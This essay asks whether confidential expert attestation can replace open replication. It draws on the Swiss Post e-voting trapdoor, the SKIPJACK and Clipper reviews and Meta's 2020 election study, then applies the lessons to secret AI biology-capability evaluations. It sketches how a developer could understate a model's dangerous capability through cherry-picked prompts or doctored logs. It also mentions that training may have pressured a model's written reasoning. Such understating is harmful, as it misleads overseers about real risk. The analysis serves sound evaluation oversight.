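Outsiders can judge a confidential review only if they later see what the reviewers saw. They have been able to do so with a Swiss internet voting system and an American cipher, and to a lesser extent with a study of Facebook. Each time, they found something that the first reviewers had missed or left out. Reviewers may miss a fault because nobody asked them to look there, because they ran out of time or lacked the right knowledge, because someone didn't tell them something relevant, or through bad luck. The remedy depends on which of these was the cause.

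### A proof of correct counting that insiders could fake

Swiss Post offered cantons an internet voting system built with the Spanish company Scytl. In the version it was preparing in 2019, four servers in turn shuffled and re-encrypted the votes before the count, so that nobody could link a ballot to a voter. Because someone who controlled a server could replace votes during the shuffle, each server had to produce a mathematical proof that the votes it passed on were the ones it had received. Auditors would check these proofs.

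On 12 March 2019, Lewis, Pereira and Teague showed in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that a server could alter votes and still produce a proof that passed verification. The weakness was in a step called a commitment, in which the server commits to a number early in the proof and reveals it later. The server must not be able to change the number in between.

In simplified form, the server commits to a number *a* by choosing a random number *r* and publishing H^r × G^a, where H and G are fixed public numbers. This binds the server only if it doesn't know which power of H equals G. Suppose it knows G = H⁵. It commits to *a* = 3 with *r* = 10, which gives H²⁵, because 10 + 5 × 3 = 25. Later it can claim it committed to *a* = 1 with *r* = 20, because 20 + 5 × 1 is also 25.

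Swiss Post's code generated these public numbers by choosing a secret power and raising a known number to it. Any server that ran the code therefore had a secret it was not supposed to have. Cryptographers call such a secret a trapdoor. An honest server would delete it, but auditors couldn't tell whether a server had done so.

To exploit the fault, a cheat had to control one of the servers and also needed either information from voters' computers or a particular choice of election settings, so an outside hacker could not have done it. Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had planted the fault. But the proofs were meant to catch dishonest insiders. The Federal Chancellery, the Swiss government office that authorises e-voting, accepted in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) that the system did not meet the legal requirements.

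The researchers reported another fault later that month. To write a proof of this kind, a computer hashes the statement being proved and uses the hash as a test question. Swiss Post's code left part of the statement out of the hash, so a cheat could work out the answer first and choose that part of the statement afterwards. The fault also affected an older system that four cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew that system from the 19 May vote. The Federal Chancellery (2019) had no indication that anyone had used the flaws to manipulate earlier votes.

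### What the official checks had covered

Basin and Capkun (2017) had already reviewed the system's security proofs in *Review of Electronic Voting Protocols, Models and Proofs*, and at first found five ways in which they fell short of the official requirements. Swiss Post and Scytl revised them, and the two reviewers then concluded that the proofs conformed. That conclusion may well have been right, but it concerned models and proofs, and Swiss Post didn't publish the code with the trapdoor until nearly two years later.

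Scytl had a security proof for the new version too, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and did not model how the software chose H and G. Haines, Lewis and colleagues report in *How not to prove your election outcome* that they later learned the system already contained code for generating these numbers safely, but the program didn't use it. As far as they know, none of the official auditors had noticed.

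The Federal Chancellery concedes in *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020) that the existing control and certification processes had not detected the flaws and were not effective enough. Its *Summary of the expert dialog* (2020) reports advice from 23 experts, who warned that dividing an examination into separate parts can leave gaps between them. They also wanted at least two cryptographers to check the protocol independently before comparing findings. The trapdoor lay in such a gap, since the program didn't supply the safe numbers that the proof assumed.

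Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni, two other specialists in the field, each found the same fault independently. That makes three separate discoveries soon after the code's release, so the fault can't be very hard for the right people to see. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for why the confidential reviewers missed it.

### The agreement they didn't sign, and an election in Australia

Researchers who registered for official access to the code had to accept a nondisclosure agreement. They could not publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last communication with the system's owners about it. Read literally, this rule would have let the owners restart the 45-day wait by sending another email.

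Lewis and colleagues never enrolled. They downloaded a copy circulating online and asked researchers with official access to confirm that it was genuine. They still reported their findings to the Chancellery and Swiss Post, and agreed with them on when to make the findings public.

Waiting 45 days would have mattered in Australia. New South Wales held a state election on 23 March, 11 days after the first report, and its iVote system also used Scytl software. iTnews' *NSW Electoral Commission confirms iVote contains critical Scytl crypto defect* reports that the commission confirmed iVote had the trapdoor and said Scytl would help it deploy a fix that week. The commission denied that the fault affected the election, saying the machine that shuffled the votes was not connected to any other computer. SBS's *Serious flaw hits NSW voting system* adds that the commission kept the machine on its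 own premises and used it only after voting closed. These measures protect well against hackers but much less well against insiders, whom the proof was meant to catch.

The commission was also confident that the other fault was irrelevant to iVote. Computerworld's *Flaw in NSW’s iVote platform confirmed by researcher* reports that Teague later wrote that this assessment "was incorrect". By then the election was over. Voters had cast 234,404 votes through iVote, 4.9% of the total, according to iTnews' *iVote uptake falls short in NSW election*.

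The public could not inspect iVote's code before that election. Haines and colleagues think the faults would probably have gone unnoticed throughout the election if Swiss law had not required Swiss Post to publish. In July 2019 the commission opened parts of the code to qualified reviewers who applied for access. *NSW releasing iVote code for review* (Bushell-Embling, 2019) reports that these reviewers had to wait at least 45 days after disclosing a bug before publicising it. That is a long wait near an election, but at least it starts on a definite date.

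### Switzerland opens the code properly

In the 2020 consultation, the experts advised against any nondisclosure agreement for source code. They also recommended a permanent programme of rewards for people who find errors, including errors in the documentation. They wanted the government or an independent committee to commission the official examinations. After the 2019 failure, the Chancellery had already commissioned three reports from outside experts, one of them by Teague and Pereira. It publishes them on its page *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019*.

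Swiss Post began to publish its redesigned system in 2021 without requiring a nondisclosure agreement, and a few cantons resumed trials in 2023. Haines (2024), an appointed examiner, still reports new problems in *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3* that violated the system's privacy and integrity goals. One came from a recent change, but another had been in the system for several years. So a fault can survive for years even when anyone may read the code and the government pays experts to read it.

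The newer reviews are at least clear about their limits. *Review of the Symbolic Models V1.4 of the Swiss Post Voting System* (Radomirović, Boureanu and Schneider, 2025) states at the start that it covers only one of the two kinds of security proof, so readers know that someone else still has to check the other.

### Five outsiders vouch for a classified cipher

In April 1993 the American government announced a plan for encryption chips that each had a spare key, split between two agencies. Law enforcement officials with legal authority could obtain both parts to decrypt a call. The chips used SKIPJACK, a cipher that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed and kept secret. Critics suspected a hidden weakness, so the government invited 11 outside experts to study the cipher and report publicly, and five accepted.

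Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993), in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, reached three conclusions:

- There was no significant risk that anyone would break SKIPJACK by trying every key in the next 30–40 years.
- There was no significant risk that anyone would break it by a shortcut.
- Its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret.

The first conclusion came from simple arithmetic. SKIPJACK's keys were 24 bits longer than those of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there were 2²⁴ times as many to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for the cost of breaking SKIPJACK to fall to what breaking DES cost in 1993.

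Less evidence supported the second conclusion. The report appeared on 28 July, about five weeks after the reviewers' first briefing, and they acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many person-years. They mostly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran their own tests, including checks for whether its output looked random and whether any keys were unusually weak. NSA staff helped program and run these tests. In accountants' terms, the reviewers did something like the work required for limited assurance, but worded their conclusion as if they had done the work for reasonable assurance.

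The government declassified SKIPJACK in June 1998. Within months, the cryptographers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir found a shortcut for breaking a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling. It was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not work on the full cipher. In 2009 cryptographers still knew of no shortcut against all 32 rounds. The reviewers' central conclusion had therefore largely held, although few readers of "no significant risk" would have guessed that removing one round would make a shortcut possible.

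The forecast about trying every key has held up less well. It relied partly on nobody having shown they could break DES, but in July 1998 a campaign group did so in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000. At the same speed, that machine would still have needed about 100,000 years to try the same share of SKIPJACK's keys. But NIST stopped approving the cipher for new encryption after 2010, well under 30 years after the forecast.

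### The weakness of 1994

The most damaging discovery about the chips came while SKIPJACK was still secret, and it didn't require knowing how SKIPJACK worked. In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later led the review of Sequoia's voting-machine code, found a way to keep the strong encryption but stop the police from listening in. Each encrypted call began with a block of data from which officials could recover the key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore try random blocks until one passed, on average after about that many attempts.

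Brickell and colleagues had also looked at this part of the system, but they left it for a later report because parts of the scheme were still being designed. Blaze's discovery doesn't contradict anything they attested, but it shows how little people can learn from a correct attestation about the question they care about, here whether the chips would give users security and give the police access.

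### "Independence by permission" at Meta

Meta worked with outside academics to study the effects of its platforms, Facebook and Instagram, on the 2020 American election. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company and controlled the research design and the interpretation. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. The academics never held the raw data on individual users, but they could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen.

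Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed Meta's 2020 US election research partnership for about three years, attending 350 online meetings and conducting 41 interviews. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), he says he considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think the partnership should be a model for others. He concluded that the research was independent, but described this as "independence by permission from Meta".

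For instance, the company influenced the order of the work by recommending that the experiments be finished first. Its researchers had told Wagner that the experiments were the part of the work least likely to show large effects. But the experiments were also the quickest part to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent.

Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one episode that fits this description, a team of academics asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood the answer to be no. After a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data, and that another team was working with a different kind. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

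### Facebook changed during the experiment

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), one of the project's papers, compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. People with the newest-first feed saw more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. Some readers took the increase in untrustworthy content as evidence that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation.

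Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that the feed Guess and colleagues treated as usual was not Meta's normal one. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% while the changes may have been in force.

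The original study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed. If the emergency changes cut that share by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been about 22%. If the changes began on election day, and so covered 51 of the 91 days, the gap would have been about 32%. These figures are rough because the two papers define untrustworthy content differently. A surge of false claims after the election could also mean that the changes cut the share by more than 24%.

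Guess and colleagues partly addressed this criticism in their original paper by warning that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That was a sensible caution about other algorithms, but readers couldn't learn from it that the algorithm being studied changed halfway through. The criticism applies less to the finding on political attitudes, though Bagchi and colleagues think the changes could have affected other results too.

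Meta's staff may not have told the academics about the emergency measures, or the academics may have known and thought them unimportant. Journalists and a congressional committee had described some of the measures, but the public still doesn't know when most of the 63 took effect or what each one did.

While some challenges suggest that the project was too favorable to Meta, at least one disputes a finding unfavorable to the company. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, argues that another of the project's papers wrongly claims that Facebook's algorithm increases ideological segregation.

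### Sorting the misses

| What the first account missed | Most likely reason | What may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| The trapdoor in the Swiss shuffle | Scope, because the checks left a gap between the proof and the code | Expertise, since few auditors know shuffle proofs well |
| The way round police access to the chips | Scope, because the reviewers left it for a later report | Time, since parts of the system were unfinished |
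| SKIPJACK's margin of one round | Time, because five weeks allowed only a few tests | Expertise, since the technique became public only in 1998 |
| Facebook's emergency changes | Incomplete disclosure, at least to readers | Scope, since Wagner's job was to observe how the team worked |

None of these misses looks like pure chance, but that may be hindsight, because almost any miss seems to have a reason once somebody has explained the fault. Chance surely played a larger part in California's voting-machine review, where the people reading the code expected to miss about half of all problems. Incomplete disclosure can also be an honest mistake, as it was with an answer on METR's checklist that Anthropic corrected.

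More skilful reviewers might not have prevented the two failures of scope. Basin and Capkun could have checked the proofs perfectly and still missed a fault in code they weren't reviewing. Similarly, a reviewer hired to regrade transcripts from the 200-task biology test could miss poor elicitation by the developer.

### Why these cases give no error rate

Outsiders can check a confidential review only if its material later becomes public, and those reviews are not a random sample. The failures described here therefore don't show that confidential reviews usually miss something serious.

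Suppose that 100 of 1,000 confidential reviews missed a serious fault, a true failure rate of 10%. If leaks and lawsuits expose 20% of these bad reviews but only 2% of the 900 good ones, outsiders will see 20 failures and 18 successes, an apparent failure rate of 53%. If developers instead choose which reviews to open and favor the good ones, they might open 20% of the good reviews and only 2% of the bad ones. Outsiders would then see two failures and 180 successes, an apparent failure rate of about 1%.

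The Swiss and Facebook cases are well known largely because critics found something wrong. SKIPJACK is a fairer test of its reviewers, because cryptographers would have studied a declassified NSA cipher whatever the 1993 report had concluded. The report's main finding survived, but one success is weak evidence, since it would be unsurprising even if confidential reviewers were wrong half the time.

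## Can a reviewer's attestation substitute for open replication?

Nobody knows how often confidential reviewers are wrong, so we can't use their record to decide whether the public should accept an attestation in place of open replication. An attestation serves some purposes of replication well and others hardly at all, so it helps to ask what people want replication for.

### What is replication for?

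The most familiar purpose of replication is to catch mistakes, and an attestation serves it well. Anyone who read enough transcripts from the 200-task biology test would notice the 400 miscounted refusals, whether they were a reviewer on the premises or a student rerunning a published test at home. But a reviewer works alone and to a deadline, whereas three separate groups soon found the same fault in Swiss Post's voting code after it was published.

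Replication can also catch dishonesty, though not always the same kinds that a review catches. Suppose the developer tried 30 prompts and reported the one that scored 41%, although another had scored 52%. Outsiders who reran the published prompt would get about 41% and suspect nothing. A reviewer with the computing logs could find the other 29 prompts. But if the developer had doctored the logs, the reviewer might believe them, while an outsider with access to the model could try new prompts and find the higher score.

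People also replicate a result to learn whether it holds under other reasonable choices, such as different tools or scoring rules. A reviewer can try some of these, but a single team tends to stick to its usual choices.

An attestation gives almost nothing to people who want to use the method themselves. A university can't run 200 secret tasks on another company's model, and a second developer can't learn from elicitation it has never seen.

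The prospect of a review, like the prospect of replication, may make a developer more careful, especially if the developer can't predict which files the reviewer will open. Random rechecks were part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. Publication exposes the whole method to criticism for years, but it has no deterrent effect if nobody examines the method.

Finally, open replication lets people who distrust both the developer and its reviewers check the results for themselves. An attestation can't do this, because it persuades only those who already trust the reviewer. Few sceptics would run a biology test themselves, but they could ask someone they trust to run it. A developer could partly offer the same option by letting its critics name one of the reviewers. A New Jersey court did something similar when it gave the plaintiffs' experts access to the state's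 voting machines.

### What does replication find that a rerun misses?

The best numbers come from the social sciences, where three large projects published results in April 2026. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* distinguishes three checks that people often confuse. Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same analysis of the same data, robustness means getting it from a different analysis of the same data, and replicability means getting it from new data. In the biology test, these would roughly correspond to rerunning the developer's scoring software on the saved transcripts, scoring those transcripts by another defensible rule, and writing 200 new tasks.

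*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, 2026) covers 110 articles from leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Independent teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article, though this varied widely. They reproduced the published results about 85% of the time. They then changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable, such as dropping outliers or adding control variables. Of the estimates that had been statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and kept the same direction.

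The figure fell to 45% when the teams changed how a study measured its outcome, though only 96 reanalyses did this. The nearest equivalent in the biology test is changing what counts as a pass, for example by requiring only one success in ten attempts.

The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, including serious ones such as large-scale data duplication and a mislabeled treatment variable. An exact rerun repeats these errors. In 23 cases, a team rewrote the analysis in different software, and the results differed in a major way for three studies and a minor way for ten. A reviewer of the biology test could do the same with little work by writing a new scoring program from the developer's published rules and running it on the 2,000 saved transcripts. If the rules excluded refusals but the developer's software counted them as failures, the two totals would differ.

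These findings are fairly encouraging for confidential review. Journal referees rarely see data or code, which helps explain how the errors got into print. A reviewer with the full protocol is in a much better position, closer to that of Brodeur's teams. The more experienced teams found lower robustness, probably because they were better at spotting weak results, so the choice of reviewer matters a great deal.

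One competent reviewer may still not be enough. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a project led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi, had at least five people independently reanalyse the data behind each of 100 studies. According to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*, 457 analysts produced 504 reanalyses. About 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study and 2% reached the opposite one, but only 34% got nearly the same estimate. Differences in the estimate are tolerable if the question is whether a policy works at all. In the biology test, they can change the result, because 41% and 51% fall on opposite sides of the danger threshold.

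Repeating a study with new data is an even harder test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 claims, or 55%, held up when researchers did this. Thirteen definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so whether a claim replicated may depend on the definition used, even when everything is public.

The three projects used different samples, so the fall from 85% to 55% isn't a reliable measure of how much harder each check is. The articles in Brodeur's sample came from journals with unusually strict rules, which probably makes the two disciplines look better than they are. Regression studies also differ greatly from tests of AI models. But a reviewer who only reruns the developer's protocol does the easiest of the three checks, and the biology result could pass that check and fail the other two.

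### The argument for accepting an attestation

The case for substitution has three premises: some evaluation methods cannot safely be published, qualified experts can judge those methods in private, and the public can rely on their conclusions. If all three are true, the public can rely on an attestation about a result it cannot replicate.

Even then, the argument covers only whether the result is right. It doesn't help the university that wants to use the test or the sceptic who rejects the third premise.

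### How much really has to stay secret?

Some evaluation material clearly should not be published, such as a set of 200 tasks that teach people to fix failed pathogen experiments. There is also a respectable argument for keeping harmless tests private. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a paper that uses game theory to show how randomised private benchmarks could push developers to improve their models broadly instead of preparing for the test.

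The strongest objection is that developers leave out much that isn't hazardous and wouldn't help anyone cheat. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) gathers about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. It checks whether the record of each result includes the few settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

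| What Reuel and colleagues measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Results missing at least one setting needed for a basic rerun | 96.5% |
| Results missing the temperature | 93.9% |
| Results for AI agents missing the evaluation plan and limits | 100% |
| Average share of basic settings reported by developers, where an outsider had reported the same test | 0.0% |
| Average share reported by the outsiders | 16.6% |
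| Pairs of model and benchmark with results from only one party | 98.2% |

These figures may somewhat overstate the problem. Reuel and colleagues drew on leaderboards, testing software and contributions from the community, so a setting that a developer had put in the appendix of a long report might count as missing. A competent engineer can also guess some settings, though a wrong guess can change the score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those gaps will be due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for, and others probably come from settings that nobody wrote down.

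Hazard therefore explains very little of why outsiders can't replicate AI evaluations. A developer can cite hazard to justify withholding its pathogen tasks, but not its temperature setting. Defenders of attestation can point out from the same numbers that open replication is rare even where it is possible, so the realistic alternative to an attestation is often no outside check at all. That is a good reason to want attestations, but it isn't a reason to stop asking developers for their settings.

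Developers' own safety policies offer little help. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes how much risk a company will accept and what measurements would show that it had exceeded that level. Someone who replicated a company's evaluation result might therefore have no firm threshold to compare it with. Seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, and a company's practice may be better or worse than its policy.

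There is wide agreement in principle that evaluation practices should improve. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the NAAIMES network, which the institute coordinates, agree that evaluators should report enough for others to replicate their results. What to withhold when a capability is dangerous remains, in their words, "an open question". In 2026 a separate group, Evals-Consensus, produced guidance using the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. AI Evaluation Digest reports that the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting the results of evaluations. Signatories from several sectors have endorsed it.

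Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who run evaluations, build AI systems or work on policy. Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy people brought up whether somebody else could rerun a test. Every policy participant also wanted to know who had reported the result, and requests for fuller documentation came mainly from them and others who use results to make decisions. Twelve interviews can't establish much, but if the pattern is general, an attestation will satisfy officials more easily than engineers, because it shows that someone other than the developer has vouched for the result but doesn't let anyone run the test.

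Habits of sharing data and code can change. In the journals Brodeur studied, the proportion of articles with data and code attached rose from 59% in 2014 to nearly 90% by 2021. Where a journal appointed an editor to enforce its sharing rule, much of the improvement came within a year.

### What can experts see that outsiders can't?

The best argument for the second premise is that a reviewer can see evidence no outside replicator could obtain, even with the full protocol. By questioning Anthropic about an answer on its checklist, METR found out that training might have put pressure on Claude's written reasoning. Outsiders could not have discovered this by rerunning Anthropic's published tests, because it concerned how the company had trained the model. The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose depend on this kind of access. For some claims, then, an attestation is better evidence than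 open replication.

The objection is that seeing a file is different from judging it, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) says in its title. The analysts in Aczél and Szászi's project had the original data, and two thirds of their estimates still differed noticeably from the published ones. If three good teams each tried to get the most out of the developer's model, they might reach 43%, 47% and 52%. Two teams would give the public a reassuring verdict and the third an alarming one. If the developer had hired only one team, nobody would know that another would have disagreed.

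One reply is that disagreement often shrinks when both sides can examine the same material. Brodeur's project sent each team's report to the original authors before release, and some disagreement remained for only 23% of the articles after this exchange. Two biologists who grade a transcript differently can usually settle it by going back to the rubric. This reply works for grading and arithmetic but much less well for elicitation, where the three teams could discuss their prompts at length and still not know what a fourth team would achieve. The second premise therefore holds for the score, but not yet for the most the model can do.

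### Why should anyone believe the experts?

The third premise is the weakest. Most people can't assess a virologist's work, but they have an indirect reason to believe what she publishes, because other virologists can read it and are motivated to find mistakes. Confidentiality mostly removes that reason. Other experts can criticise the wording of an attestation, but they can't tell whether the reviewer graded the transcripts correctly. People who suspect that the reviewer is protecting the developer have some grounds for worry. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

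Investors rely on audits of accounts they will never see, which a defender can cite as a precedent for attestation. But an auditor's mistakes tend to be discovered, because a company with false accounts may run out of money, and then regulators reopen the file and investors sue. A mistaken attestation about the biology test might never be discovered. If the true score is 51%, the reviewer's reputation survives as long as nobody tries to make a pathogen with the model, and if somebody does, the public learns of the mistake far too late.

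The public therefore has less reason to trust a reviewer of AI evaluations than an accountant, even if both are equally careful. The remedy is to create the feedback that events don't provide, for example by rechecking finished reviews at random.

### Why a second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake

Specialists in AI evaluation often come from the same few companies and read the same guides, so they tend to overlook the same faults. This limits how much adding reviewers makes an attestation more reliable. If three reviewers each miss 30% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fault only 2.7% of the time, but the rate is higher when their mistakes are correlated.

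Suppose three quarters of the serious faults in biology tests are in the software or statistics and the rest are in the biology. An evaluation engineer misses 10% of the software and statistical faults and 90% of the biological ones, or 30% overall. A biologist misses 37% of the first kind and 10% of the second, also about 30% overall. Within each kind, reviewers miss faults independently of one another.

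| Who reviews the test | Chance that they all miss a serious fault |
|---|---|
| One engineer, or one biologist | 30% |
| Three engineers | 18% |
| One engineer and one biologist | 5% |

The figures are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their exact values. Three engineers mostly find the same faults, while the engineer and the biologist each find faults the other misses. When reviewers are scarce, a developer would do better to hire two with different training than three with the same training.

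Reviewers who work from the same file tend to miss the same faults, just as reviewers with the same background do. If the developer has left a batch of runs out of the file, every reviewer who relies on it will miss them, however varied their expertise. If 4% of faults can't be detected from the shared material, adding reviewers cannot bring the chance of missing a fault below 4%. Reviewers who regrade transcripts with the same AI model will also repeat that model's errors.

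### Different reviewers, different methods

Since shared habits cause the problem, reviewers should vary their methods as well as their backgrounds. In the biology test, one reviewer could regrade transcripts by hand, another could write a new scoring program, and a third could replace the developer's prompts with its own. They should work separately and write down their findings before comparing them. The experts consulted by the Swiss government recommended this approach for checking voting protocols.

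A developer with three reviewers should expect at least one to object. In Aczél and Szászi's project, 74% of reanalyses agreed with the original conclusion. If each reviewer had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the developer, at least one would disagree about 60% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because objections tend to cluster on the weaker results. Even so, if one objection were enough to reject an evaluation, many sound evaluations would be rejected, and developers would start looking for reviewers who never object. It would be better to publish every reviewer's result, so that readers see a range, such as 41% to 47%, instead of a single approved number.

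### A fresh test by another team

A second team could also write its own 200 tasks, which would avoid any faults in the developer's tasks. If it also got 41%, combining the two tests would narrow the worst-case 95% confidence interval from 34–48% to 36–46%, a little further from the threshold.

The difficulty usually comes when the scores differ. If the second team gets 53%, the developer can reply that the new tasks are easier. They could settle this by running both tests on the same open-weight model. If that model scores 30% on the developer's tasks and 42% on the new ones, the new tasks are easier, and the 53% is less alarming. If it scores 30% on both, the developer's explanation looks much weaker. Neither side has to show the other its tasks, though the developer would need to let a reviewer watch the comparison.

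### Open replication on a harmless twin

A more ambitious idea is for the developer to write a second test that outsiders can replicate in full. It would have the same structure as the secret test, with, say, 200 tasks about brewing yeast that won't rise or a harmless bacterium that won't grow. The developer would publish everything, including tasks, answers, prompts, scoring software and transcripts. The confidential reviewer would then confirm that the secret test used the same software and the same kind of prompts.

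Anyone could now look for bugs in the scoring or for better ways to elicit the model's abilities. If a student raised the score on the harmless test from 45% to 60% with a cleverer prompt, the developer would have to try that prompt on the secret test or explain why not. Of the partial remedies, this one most helps people who want to build on the method and people who distrust everyone involved.

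The twin would miss some faults, such as a wrong answer in the secret tasks. It might also hide the error in this example, where refusals were counted as failures, because questions about yeast shouldn't trigger refusals. Outsiders might notice the rule in the scoring software, but the published transcripts wouldn't show that this had happened 400 times. A model that does well on yeast may do badly on viruses, so the twin's score would mean little. The reviewer would still have to vouch for the result, because the twin tests only the developer's method.

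NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group on biology evaluations that plans to validate and develop methods without requesting or exchanging benchmark content, evaluation data, source code or model weights. This falls some way short of a public twin, but it suggests that experts expect to make progress on the method while keeping the tasks secret.

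### Publishing the method later

Some secrets lose their value over time, so a developer could promise to release its protocol after, say, two years. A hash of the protocol, published at the start, would prove that the developer hadn't altered it in the meantime. The American government did something similar when it declassified the SKIPJACK cipher five years after outside experts had vouched for it, which allowed cryptographers to judge both the cipher and the experts.

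How long a developer should wait before releasing withheld material depends on why it withheld it. Temperature settings and the number of refusals can be published immediately. Tasks kept private so that models don't learn the answers can be released once the developer stops using them. Prompts and software that were trade secrets may be worthless to rivals after two years. But a protocol for fixing a failed pathogen experiment is as dangerous in 2030 as in 2027, so a fixed release date would be reckless for the most hazardous tasks. The developer could deposit those with a government institute, which could let new reviewers examine them later.

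The developer would also have to keep the old model available so that outsiders could rerun the protocol as well as read it. A late release can't help anyone decide whether to trust the model when it first comes out. But it can make a reviewer more careful, since other experts will eventually see the transcripts it graded, and it can gradually give the public the track record that the third premise lacks.

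To estimate how often reviewers miss serious faults, someone other than the developer should choose at random which review files to open. If outsiders examined 50 randomly chosen reviews and found that five had missed a serious fault, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3–22%. That range is wide, and it doesn't account for faults the outsiders also missed. The estimate would still be far better evidence than leaks and lawsuits have produced so far.
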